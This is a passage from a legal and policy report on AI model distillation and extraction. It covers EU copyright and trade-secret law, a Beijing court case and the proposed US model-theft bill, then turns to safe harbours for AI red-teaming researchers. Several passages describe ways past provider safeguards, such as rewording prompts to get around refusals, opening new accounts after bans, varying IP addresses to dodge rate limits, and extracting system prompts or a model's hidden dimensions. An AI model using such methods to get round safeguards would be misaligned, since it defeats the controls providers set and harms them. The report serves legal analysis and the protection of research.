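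Lawyers at Sidley Austin reach a similar view in Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026). They call copyright in weights doubtful because EU law protects human creative choices and weights are produced by an automated calculation, though they note that the Court of Justice has not ruled on the question. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), from the French law firm Dreyfus, also calls the status of weights uncertain. Wolters Kluwer's *The Jungle Bird, El Diablo, and the Zombie* considers the possibility that a model is a computer program but falls at least partly outside copyright protection.

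A provider might be better off if weights were not a program. It would lose a copyright claim, but that claim is of little use against distillation because a distiller doesn't copy the weights. It could then argue that Article 5(3) doesn't apply to the weights and that its contract can forbid people to study them. A customer could reply that the directive covers programs "in any form", and that the weights do nothing until software runs them. It would be odd if customers had a right to study the small program that runs the model but not the large file that determines its answers.

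Weights might instead qualify as a database, a possibility Quintais (2025) lists among the key open questions in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*. EU law gives database makers a special right if they invest substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting data. According to Chambers, investment in creating the data doesn't count, which is a problem for a developer whose training process creates the weights. The right would also fit distillation poorly, because it covers taking a database's contents, and a distiller collects the model's answers instead of its weights.

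### Whether an API customer has a copy

World Programming had the Learning Edition on its own computers, whereas an API customer sends text to a model on the provider's computers and never receives a copy of the program. Article 5(3) refers to a person with "a right to use a copy", so on a literal reading it doesn't cover API customers.

The rest of the Software Directive gives them some support. Recital 14, in the explanatory text before the articles, says that people entitled to use a program should be free to study it, and doesn't mention a copy. The Court of Justice also explained that Article 5(3) is meant to stop owners from using licences to protect ideas that copyright does not cover. If the right depended on where the program ran, a software company could avoid it by moving its program to a server.

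A provider could answer that Article 5 lists exceptions to copyright. A licensee needs an exception because loading or storing a program copies it, but someone who only sends questions copies no code and doesn't need one. This argument fits the wording more closely than the customer's, which relies on the article's purpose. Until a court decides, an outside tester in Europe can't safely assume that a provider's ban is void.

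People who download an open-weight model are in a much stronger position to claim the right to study it because they have a copy. They also need the right least, since they can inspect the weights directly.

Someone who uses a false identity or evades a ban would struggle to rely on this right under either reading, because it covers only what people learn from permitted use. World Programming bought its copies lawfully and had permission to run them, unlike the operators of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported.

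### Testing a model or training on its answers

European copyright law offers a provider little help against distillation, even if a model's weights count as a program. A student model can imitate a teacher's behaviour without containing any of its code, and under the 2012 ruling copyright doesn't protect a program's behaviour. *Developing and protecting AI systems*, a guide from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says that a competitor who observes software and writes its own code generally doesn't infringe. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* compares distillation to this kind of study and describes contract law as the main area of dispute.

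Copying text can still infringe copyright, as World Programming's copying from SAS's manuals did. Chambers suggests that an elaborate system prompt might qualify for copyright, while a short, functional one probably wouldn't.

If Article 5(3) applies to AI services, it should protect an auditor who sends 5,000 questions to find out whether a model's advice changes with the name of the person asking, since that tests how the program functions. A distiller has a weaker claim, because it can put the answers straight into a training set without working out any idea or principle. World Programming's developers, by contrast, had to infer a rule from the outputs and then write code for it, as with the missing value in the example. The provider could also argue that its customers are free to observe the model, and that its terms restrict only what they do with the answers afterwards.

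The distiller could point out that SAS's licence also limited the purposes the program could be used for, and that this didn't stop World Programming from using what it learned to build a rival. The High Court's questions also described conduct quite close to distillation. World Programming had run the same test scripts through both programs to compare their outputs. It had also made SAS's program print the state it assigned to each American zip code, so that World Programming's own program would give the same response even where SAS's data differed from official records. The Court of Justice did not exclude any of this from its answer.

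The ruling therefore casts more doubt on a ban on testing than on a ban on training competing models. An auditor's surrogate falls between the two, because the auditor trains it on the original model's answers to learn how the original works. OpenAI's European terms make a similar distinction, since they include an exception where the law requires one for the ban on reverse engineering but not for the ban on training competing models.

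### Trade secrets and the contract

The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), differs in letting contracts restrict reverse engineering. It allows people to obtain a trade secret by observing, studying, taking apart or testing a product, if the product is publicly available or lawfully held by someone with no "legally valid duty" to limit what they acquire. Recital 16 says that reverse engineering a lawfully acquired product is lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed", but adds that the law can limit such agreements.

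| | Software Directive | Trade Secrets Directive |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Computer programs | Secret information of any kind that has commercial value because it is secret |
| Who may study the product | Someone with the right to use a copy | Anyone, if the product is publicly available; otherwise a lawful holder |
| Effect of a contract that bans study | The ban is void | The ban can make reverse engineering unlawful |

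Suppose a team in Madrid repeats the 2024 attack on a closed model and calculates its hidden width, which the provider keeps secret and forbids users to extract under its terms. If the Software Directive covers the team, the ban is void, so the team has no legally valid duty to stop and can rely on the trade secret rules as well. If it doesn't, the ban may stand, and the same calculation may be an unlawful acquisition of a trade secret. The team's best remaining argument would be that the provider has made the model available to the public, and that under the wording of Article 3, contractual limits apply only to products in someone's possession. That argument is less certain because Recital 16 doesn't draw the same distinction.

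The Software Directive doesn't fully remove the conflict. The article that voids bans on study also leaves trade secret and contract law unaffected. A court would have to decide how far a provider can use those laws to prevent the study that Article 5(3) permits.

In ordinary distillation, it is harder to identify a secret that was taken. Weights can qualify as trade secrets if a company keeps them confidential, but distillation doesn't reveal them. Jenkins (2026), in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude*, shares Sokhansanj's doubt that widely available answers can be called secret, and sees no obvious reason to treat prompting a public AI service differently from other reverse engineering. Chambers is more cautious, describing the law as less settled when a model infers confidential information without reproducing its source.

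Other European laws might limit a provider's terms. Jenkins thinks it is debatable whether Anthropic's restrictions are unfair under EU rules on contract terms. He suggests that they deserve closer scrutiny under competition law if the company has significant market power. Neither set of rules gives a researcher much certainty before starting a project.

The Trade Secrets Directive also recognises the provider's complaint. According to Recital 17, competitors can now easily reverse-engineer some products, and "parasitic copying" can exploit the original developer's reputation and work. The directive leaves this problem to national unfair competition laws, but the recital includes a request for the European Commission to examine whether the EU should act.

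### A copied model in a Chinese court

Chinese courts have already used unfair competition law to protect a model. Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, had trained a model on drawings it commissioned from artists to turn photos and videos of people into animated characters. It sued Yiruike, whose B612 app offered a similar effect. On 31 March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment for Douyin, according to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). The two models had nearly identical architectures and closely matching data in their convolutional layers, which detect patterns in images, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences.

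The court relied on the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, not on copyright. Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a commercial advantage from it. Yiruike had used the model's architecture and parameters without permission, which the court considered contrary to business ethics in the field. China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to recognise a model's structure and parameters as protected competitive interests.

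Yiruike had copied the model itself, so the case doesn't decide whether training on another model's answers is unfair. A distilled model usually has a different architecture and different weights, so a comparison like the one in Beijing would show little in common. A provider would have to rely on the court's broader reasoning about investment and business ethics, which could extend to distillation. But a defendant could cite the Chinese government's defence of distillation as evidence of what the industry considers ethical.

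## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

No American court has decided whether mass distillation breaks existing law, and Congress has passed no statute on the subject. In the same week of April 2026, a House committee approved a bill that would let officials name and punish foreign distillers, and the White House published a memorandum on the practice. Both were responses to distillation campaigns that American companies attributed to Chinese laboratories. The bill's wording also covers some research in friendly countries.

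### The White House memorandum

Kratsios's office released the memorandum, known as NSTM-4, on 23 April. It refers to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" by foreign entities based mainly in China, as quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The administration promised to tell American AI companies who was behind such campaigns and how they worked, to help the companies coordinate, and to work with them to develop best practices for detection and defence. It also promised to explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

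These promises don't penalize anyone, but the diplomacy began quickly. On 24 April the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn foreign governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. Kratsios's public accusation against Moonshot followed in July.

### What the bill would do

Representatives Huizenga and Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced H.R. 8283 on 15 April. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the government 180 days to identify "entities of concern" that have carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models, and those that run networks of fraudulent accounts. Officials would also have to estimate the number of attempted attacks over two years, examine how well detection methods work, and name any foreign government agencies that helped.

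Such an assessment could answer some questions that the companies' own reports leave open. Just Security says a finding on how much each laboratory's models depend on distillation would be especially valuable, because the public record doesn't show it. But the bill doesn't expressly require that finding. The closest item is an assessment of the economic and security consequences of successful attacks, which officials could complete without measuring how much any model improved.

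Three kinds of consequence could follow:

| Measure | Who it covers | Is it automatic? |
|---|---|---|
| Public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" | Those the government identifies as having conducted or directed an attack in the past year | Yes |
| Entity List | Attackers, account networks that helped them, and affiliates at least 50% owned | No, a committee of officials votes |
| Blocking sanctions | Entities of concern that attacked models or ran account networks | No, the president decides |

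Exporters need a licence to send specified American goods, software and technology to anyone on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Blocking sanctions are harsher because they freeze a company's property in the United States and prohibit Americans from dealing with it, with exceptions for purposes such as humanitarian aid. The bill doesn't waive the usual requirement that the president declare a national emergency before imposing blocking sanctions.

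The committee must hold its Entity List vote within 210 days of the bill becoming law, but the vote covers only attacks that happen after the assessment is complete. If the assessment takes the full 180 days, the vote will cover at most 30 days of attacks, and the bill sets no date for another vote. The campaigns reported in 2026 would probably fall outside the vote, although the president could still impose sanctions for them. The timing may be meant to give companies a chance to stop, or it may be a drafting mistake.

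The public list has a similar problem because it covers attacks from the past year, but the government must publish it for up to five years. A company that stopped after one attack might drop off the list after a year or remain on it for five.

### From the committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 43 to 0 on 22 April to send the bill to the full House. Before the vote, the committee adopted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which Huizenga had proposed. In June Huizenga tried a second route, the annual defence authorisation bill. Congress passes one every year, so members often try to attach other bills to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) contains nearly the same text as the version the committee approved:

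| | Introduced, April | Committee version, April | Defence bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses attacks and keeps the public list | State Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Can add countries of concern | State Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
| Imposes sanctions | President, through the Secretary of State | President | President |
| Definition of an attack | Three alternative conditions | Unchanged | Unchanged |
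| Definition of an entity of concern | Includes foreign attackers anywhere | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The changes make the bill tidier but do not narrow it. The introduced version split the work, with the State Department making the assessment and the Commerce Department reporting on it.

According to the House Rules Committee, members could offer only the amendments that the committee had selected, so submitting one didn't guarantee a vote on it. The House passed the defence bill in July (House Republicans, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions on 6 October.

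The act had not become law by 15 November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), an article for a student publication, urged Congress to pass it and the government to put the laboratories implicated in distillation on the Entity List. The government can list them without the act. Just Security argued in the spring that officials should consider their existing powers without waiting for Congress, and AEI's *Trump Should Crack Down on Chinese AI Distillation* (2026) made a similar case in October.

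### What counts as an attack

Under the bill, a model extraction attack is the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The querying must also meet at least one of these conditions:

- It gets around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions.
- It uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials.
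- It breaks terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

A developer can therefore commit an attack without deceiving anyone. If a Brazilian company opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a model that the terms forbid, it meets the last condition. Under existing American law, the company would mainly risk losing its account and facing a contract claim, which a court might reject. Under the bill, the same breach could lead to federal sanctions even if a court would not enforce the contract.

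Officials may infer the purpose of the querying from all the circumstances, including its volume and pattern, its focus on particular capabilities, the use of coordinated accounts, and whether it coincides with the development of another model. Most of these signs are also consistent with a benchmark or an audit. But they are only evidence of purpose, so the government would still have to show that the querying met one of the three conditions.

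The bill excludes training that complies with the provider's terms, falls under an exception in those terms, or has the owner's express permission. It has no separate exception for research, non-commercial work or small models.

The bill also doesn't define "capabilities". The opening section gives weights and architecture as examples, but ordinary distillation recovers neither. A distiller could argue that its student model learned only behaviour, though officials would probably reject that reading because it would defeat the bill's purpose. The examples better fit the 2024 attack on OpenAI's last layer, but that research would still fall outside the definition because the team measured a model to show that this was possible, not to build or improve another one.

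### Who counts as an entity of concern

Two parts of the term's definition cover companies based in China or Russia, or controlled from either country. The government could add some other countries already subject to American arms restrictions. A third part covers any foreign person, even in an allied country such as France or Japan, who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model.

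For attackers, this last part makes the list of countries almost irrelevant. The list matters more for companies that only resell access. An independent reseller in Singapore that knowingly supplies a Chinese laboratory with accounts would be a "fraudulent account network provider" under the bill. But it may not be an entity of concern, because it isn't based in a listed country, controlled from one or extracting anything itself. The Entity List vote could apply to it, but the president's sanctions power apparently couldn't. The bill may therefore allow sanctions against a French auditor but not against a business that helps distillers hide.

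### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose a provider's terms forbid customers to train any other model on its outputs. Everyone below except the Chinese developer uses an honest account:

| Who is querying | Trains another model? | Model extraction attack? | Entity of concern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A British team that tests a model and publishes its error rate | No | No | No |
| A French team that trains a surrogate for an audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
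| An American university that trains the same surrogate | Yes | Yes | No |
| A Chinese developer that trains a chatbot using false accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The British team's testing alone isn't an attack, even if it breaks the provider's rules by testing jailbreaks, because the team has no other model to train or improve. Officials could still misread its purpose, since a team that sends 5,000 programming questions in one template during the week a rival model is in development will show several of the listed signs. The team should be able to answer the suspicion by pointing to its published results and the absence of any trained model.

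The word "improve" creates a harder case. The team might report that one company's model handles medical questions better than another's, and the second company might use the published answers to correct its own model. The team would then have helped improve a model, though that was not why it ran the test. The text would be less reassuring if the second company had commissioned the test to improve its model.

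The French team's surrogate is another AI model, and under the bill, the reason for training it doesn't matter. On the assumed terms, the team has committed an attack, which makes it an entity of concern. If the government identified the team in its assessment, it would have to put the team on the public list, but Entity List placement and sanctions would remain optional.

The companies' actual terms make the answer less certain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid only models that compete with theirs, and a private surrogate for finding bias hardly competes with a commercial chatbot. If it doesn't, the last condition isn't met. But OpenAI's business terms also ban "model extraction" as a form of reverse engineering, and the first condition covers anyone who circumvents "contractual" access controls. If that phrase included every contractual ban, the carefully limited last condition would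 be pointless. A court would therefore have good reason to read the phrase more narrowly, but the bill doesn't define it.

If the EU's Software Directive makes a provider's ban on study void, the French team could argue that it hasn't violated any valid restriction. The American bill doesn't address terms that are unenforceable where the user lives. The team's best practical protection may be that officials have little reason to pursue a small audit in Paris, but they could still choose to.

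The American university's work meets the definition of an attack in the same way as the French team's, but the university isn't a foreign person and so can't be an entity of concern. The first assessment and the sanctions wouldn't apply to it. The bill is slightly less clear about the public list, which refers to "specific individuals and entities of concern", and the government's later assessments, which cover attacks without specifying who committed them. Reading either provision to include Americans would conflict with the bill's stated aim of stopping foreign adversaries.

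A joint project could still cause problems, because if the university and the French team train one surrogate together, only the French partner can become an entity of concern. The bill also doesn't define "United States person", so it isn't clear whether a French doctoral student working at the university counts as foreign.

The bill was written for the case of the Chinese developer. The developer uses false credentials, gets around geographic restrictions and breaks the terms, and any one of these would be enough to meet the bill's definition. If it used the false credentials only to compare the model's scores with those of its own model, it might fall outside the definition, because the deception counts only when the purpose is to copy or improve a model.

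The Act may also not cover buying other people's conversations, as Anthropic accuses SenseTime of doing. The conditions apply to "such querying", and a buyer hasn't queried anything. The government could argue that a company that commissioned the collection had directed an attack. That argument would be weaker against a developer who bought an existing dataset, and it would fail against one who used only public web pages.

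### Changes that critics want

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Maldonado supports passing the bill after Congress narrows it. Maldonado objects most strongly to making federal sanctions depend on terms of service, because these private contracts differ between companies, change often and forbid some conduct that poses little security risk.

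The objection is convincing, although the bill's last condition covers only breaches of terms that specifically ban the relevant kind of training. A provider could still widen the law's reach by editing its contract. If OpenAI extended its ban from competing models to all other models, building the French team's surrogate could count as an attack under the last condition, even though the team's work hadn't changed.

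Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. This resembles Sokhansanj's proposal to focus on how distillers get access, and it would not cover honest auditors. It might also fail to cover a Chinese developer that set up an honestly registered subsidiary in a permitted country. Congress could address that gap by keeping the terms-of-service condition for companies based in or controlled from a country of concern and requiring fraud for everyone else.

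Maldonado expects the government to rely heavily on AI companies' own disclosures as evidence for the public list, so an organisation could suffer serious harm from an accusation it can't examine. The bill sets no standard of proof for the list and no procedure for challenging a listing. It also forbids officials from publishing a model owner's confidential information without the owner's permission, so an accuser could supply the main evidence and then prevent the accused from seeing it.

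Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each designation that still protects classified sources. Supporters of the bill can fairly reply that the present system is even less open. Just Security points out that the government already builds Entity List and sanctions cases on undisclosed records, and that an unclassified report to Congress with annual updates would make part of that work public. But the report can have a classified annex, and the bill doesn't require it to explain each case separately. Maldonado's summary would take little effort and would make the list more credible in both Beijing and Washington.

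Maldonado also asks for explicit safe harbours for academic research, legitimate security testing and open-source development. The bill already calls authorised training a legitimate research method, and its supporters might cite this in reply. But that doesn't help much when the provider decides what to authorise, especially if the researcher wants to check a claim the provider would rather leave unchecked.

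Maldonado's last request is that Congress write into the law a distinction between distilling a lawfully licensed model and using fake accounts, which Maldonado accepts are very different. The request concerns the government's own models. The Defense Department wants to buy AI without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military work. Research Maldonado cites found that commercial models refused up to 98% of relevant military queries, so the department might want to train around those refusals.

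Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, accuses Washington of a double standard for calling training on the world's writing fair use but Chinese training on American outputs a malicious attack. The charge is strongest against the bill's condition on broken terms and weak against its conditions on fraud and evaded controls.

### The case for deterrence

Just Security argues that private defences can't stop distillation because Chinese laboratories gain a lot from it and lose very little when a provider catches them. It argues that only the government can make the penalty large enough to deter them.

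The penalty needed to deter distillation depends on the chance of being caught. If distillation saves a laboratory $50 million and the laboratory expects a one in ten chance of sanctions, the sanctions must cost it more than $500 million to make distillation unprofitable. Better attribution would reduce the penalty needed, which is a good argument for the assessment even if nobody is ever sanctioned.

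The article also defends the president's freedom not to impose sanctions. The government could withhold them if laboratories abandoned their account networks and made commitments it could verify, but automatic sanctions would leave it nothing to bargain with. This discretion also makes the threat of sanctions less credible, and Just Security acknowledges a long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft of intellectual property.

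*Endorsements* (2026), from FDD Action, the advocacy affiliate of the think tank FDD, claims that the bill would close a loophole in chip export controls, since China can distil American models instead of training its own. This overstates the difference between the two, because distillation also requires chips.

Sanctions also work poorly once a capability has spread. Just Security cites research suggesting that capabilities extracted by a few companies reach other Chinese laboratories through published techniques and open-weight releases. Adding the company that first extracted a capability to a sanctions list does not remove copies of the weights already downloaded.

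Some of the burden would fall on American businesses. Cloud companies and API resellers would have to screen customers for links to listed companies, and industry groups have already complained about this. Blocking sanctions could disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Just Security argues that the security stakes justify action anyway, but recommends licences and transition periods to limit the damage.

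The deterrence argument is strongest for large, repeated campaigns through false accounts, where the conduct is deliberate and a penalty might change it. It gives little reason for the bill to cover the French audit. Removing such research from the bill would barely weaken deterrence, and might make it easier to persuade European governments to help against account networks, which both Maldonado and Just Security consider important.

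### Two companion bills

Uncertainty about competition law has made AI companies wary of sharing information about distillers. Just Security cites an April Bloomberg report that they were sharing little, even through the Frontier Model Forum. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would give them a legal exemption. It would cover information shared in good faith solely to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk, according to *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the release of a high-risk model if they gave written notice first.

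The exemption wouldn't excuse anti-competitive conduct, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused it. The sponsors modelled the bill on a 2015 law for sharing information about cyberattacks. That law was due to expire in December 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

The bill would give independent researchers some protection. Its exemption applies to organisations outside the federal government, so a research group could presumably use it to share a warning about a security risk. As the sponsors describe it, though, the bill wouldn't protect researchers from account bans, contract claims or computer-access law over the testing they did to find the risk. It could also make a mistaken ban worse, because if one provider wrongly identified an auditor as a distiller and shared the account details, other providers might block the same person.

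A more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared on 22 October. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation attacks by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Representative Harrigan, who sponsors the bill with Whitesides, fears that rivals will stay six to 12 months behind the United States for 5% to 10% of the cost, then overtake it if the American market falters.

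NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that supports open models. The bill defines an entity of concern more narrowly than H.R. 8283 does. The definition covers foreign people and organisations based in the four countries or directed by companies there. A French auditor wouldn't qualify automatically, although NIST's director could designate others.

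Johnson does not describe a safe harbour for independent researchers in this bill either. NIST's guidance could still help them by distinguishing audits from attacks and advising providers on how to verify testers. But the guidance would be voluntary, so a provider could follow the advice on blocking distillers and ignore the advice on admitting researchers.

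## Protection for researchers and what remains permissible

Researchers were asking AI companies for protection two years before Congress took up distillation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. Some companies, bug-bounty platforms and regulators have since adopted parts of the idea, but mostly for people who test how a model behaves. People who recover a model's hidden numbers, or train another model on its answers, have much less protection.

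### The 2024 proposal

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Four had some form of access programme for researchers. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their rules. Only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had a visible appeals process, and no company offered all three measures.

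The team knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. One was Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the proposal, who had reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly and kept the subscription fees. The paper withholds most of the other cases to protect those involved, and its account of how researchers react comes from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues. Some researchers said they chose to study milder attacks or shared findings only with close contacts. These accounts show that bans happen and that researchers worry about them, but not how often either stops a project.

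The proposal includes separate protections against lawsuits and account bans. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to bring claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and waives any terms of service that would forbid the research. Under a technical safe harbour, it makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and it reviews and reverses mistaken bans. Suppose a team plans to send 3,000 jailbreak prompts and the company closes its account after 500. The team would need the technical safe harbour to finish the study and the legal one to publish it without risking a lawsuit.

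In return, researchers would have to limit their tests to the systems the company listed and avoid disrupting the service or reading other people's data. They would also have to report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

Longpre and colleagues say the most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves at the time. Under the proposal, researchers would have to justify their conduct afterwards, in court if necessary, so a criminal would gain nothing by claiming to be a researcher. That works well for lawsuits, which take months, but less well for bans, because a provider may close an account within hours, before anyone could judge the user's motives. The team therefore suggested that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in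 advance, or that companies at least offer an independently reviewed appeal.

A company can waive only its own legal claims, so it can't stop a prosecutor from charging a researcher. In some places, generating certain images is a crime even when done for testing. According to CyberScoop, the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't clearly cover tests for bias or other harmful answers.

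The team published its proposal with an open letter to the companies. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the letter was signed by researchers, practitioners and advocates and focused on closed models with millions of users. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) then made the case to policymakers, pointing out that Congress already encouraged companies to protect security researchers but had done nothing similar for AI safety research.

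### What companies and platforms have adopted

In response to an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by many of the same researchers, deals more with procedure. It recommends a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who report flaws, and a shared system for passing reports to every company affected. The shared system would help when a jailbreak found on one company's model also works on another's.

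In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies can adopt. HackerOne (2026) says it gives testers clear authorisation and legal protection. Ilona Cohen, the company's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that it built on the Justice Department's policy and on HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. The new text also covers people who study AI safety and unintended behaviour. It helps a researcher only if the company that owns the model has adopted it.

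Other policies still focus on security. IBM (2025) protects people who test or investigate a "security flaw or vulnerability" and use what they learn mainly to make systems safer. To qualify, a researcher who found that a model gave women worse financial advice would have to argue that bias is a security flaw. OpenAI likewise invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws through its bug bounty.

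Extraction fits these policies poorly. Longpre and colleagues' draft covers investigation of a system's behaviour, including behaviour that the usage policy forbids. A team that calculated a model's hidden width could present the result as a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues did so, but they had OpenAI's approval. Training a surrogate on a model's answers could count as investigating the model's behaviour, but the draft commitments, OpenAI's 2024 categories and IBM's definition do not mention such training. HackerOne presents its framework as protection for testing.

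A researcher therefore shouldn't assume that a promise about red teaming covers training a surrogate. In its guidance on the older security framework, HackerOne advises people to clarify borderline conduct before they begin. For a surrogate, that means getting written permission that explicitly covers both the queries and the training.

### Why the Copyright Office refused an exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. This can prevent lawful uses of the work, such as repairing a machine that runs on locked software, so the Librarian of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years on the advice of the Copyright Office. One exemption covers good-faith security research, but researchers feared that it didn't cover tests for discrimination or harmful answers.

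The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers a petition to fill this gap. The original petition concerned research into bias in generative models, but its supporters, including HackerOne and several of the safe-harbour authors, asked for a broader exemption for "trustworthiness" research. The Justice Department's computer crime section wrote to stress the value of such work. The head of the Copyright Office agreed that it was valuable but recommended refusing the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) confirms that the Librarian accepted the whole recommendation.

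The Office's main reason was that section 1201 wasn't causing the problem. A company that runs a model on its own servers can close a researcher's account regardless of what copyright law permits, and an exemption wouldn't require the company to reopen it. The Office cited Longpre and colleagues' own statement that legal protection doesn't prevent suspensions.

It also found that the researchers' methods probably didn't break section 1201 in the first place:

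| Barrier | How a researcher gets past it | Why this probably isn't circumvention |
|---|---|---|
| Account check | Opens a new account or borrows a colleague's | Most trial courts have held that entering valid credentials doesn't bypass the check, even without permission to use them |
| Limit on the number of requests | Waits longer between requests or changes IP address | The limit doesn't control access to a work, and waiting complies with it |
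| Refusals and filters | Rewords the prompt | The system processes the prompt like any other, and countless other prompts get through anyway |

The supporters had little evidence that section 1201 had stopped any research. In one study they cited, the researchers cut back their tests of Baidu's Ernie chatbot because repeated jailbreak attempts led to suspension, but they didn't mention fearing a copyright claim. Southen had finished the Midjourney study by opening new accounts, and nothing showed that Midjourney had threatened a section 1201 claim over those accounts. The Office also worried that granting an unnecessary exemption would imply that researchers it didn't cover were breaking the law.

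The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* calls this reasoning good news because common research techniques don't violate section 1201 on their own. That is a fair reading, but the Office described what was likely based on a limited record, and a court could disagree. The Office also said it wasn't approving opening new accounts to get around a ban, which remains risky under the CFAA.

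The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which the Copyright Office must consult, disagreed with the Office on one point. It argued that a jailbreak prompt circumvents a technological measure if it extracts a system prompt that the model was trained not to reveal. OpenEvidence relied on a similar argument against Pathway Medical four months later. The Copyright Office's reasoning weakens that argument, but no judge ruled on it.

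Section 1201 lists decrypting a work as a form of circumvention, so cracking the encryption on a model's hidden reasoning would be much closer to what the statute mainly prohibits than getting the model to repeat that reasoning. But the section protects access only to copyrighted works, and a model's own text may not be copyrighted.

The next round of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The petition period closed in August 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. In October the Office sorted the requests for new or broader exemptions into ten classes and said it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs further evidence. The exemption for security research should therefore survive. Supporters' comments on the ten classes are due on 7 December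 2026, opponents' on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. A new request for AI research would have to overcome the objection that defeated the last one, for example by citing a project that a company had stopped by threatening a section 1201 claim.

### Testing with permission

Researchers can avoid many of these legal questions by getting a company's permission. Access programmes offer selected outsiders free credits or a closer look at a model. But Longpre and colleagues reported that programmes often didn't tell applicants they had been rejected, and that knowing someone at OpenAI seemed to help. Companies also invite or hire outsiders to test models before release. These evaluators may see more than any customer, but the company chooses them, and they may hesitate to publish something that could keep them from being invited again.

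Government institutes depend less on a company's goodwill, but they still depend on it somewhat. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily agreed to let CAISI, the US government institute then called the AI Safety Institute, test their new models before and after release. CAISI didn't need an agreement to evaluate DeepSeek's models, because it could download the weights.

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance with the Act when the company's documents don't settle the question or to investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale risks from the most capable models. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or by other means. It has been able to use these powers since August 2026 and can fine a company that refuses access. The Act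 doesn't give universities the same right of access. A researcher who suspects a fault can alert the authorities but can't make them investigate. Confidentiality rules also limit what the Commission may publish.

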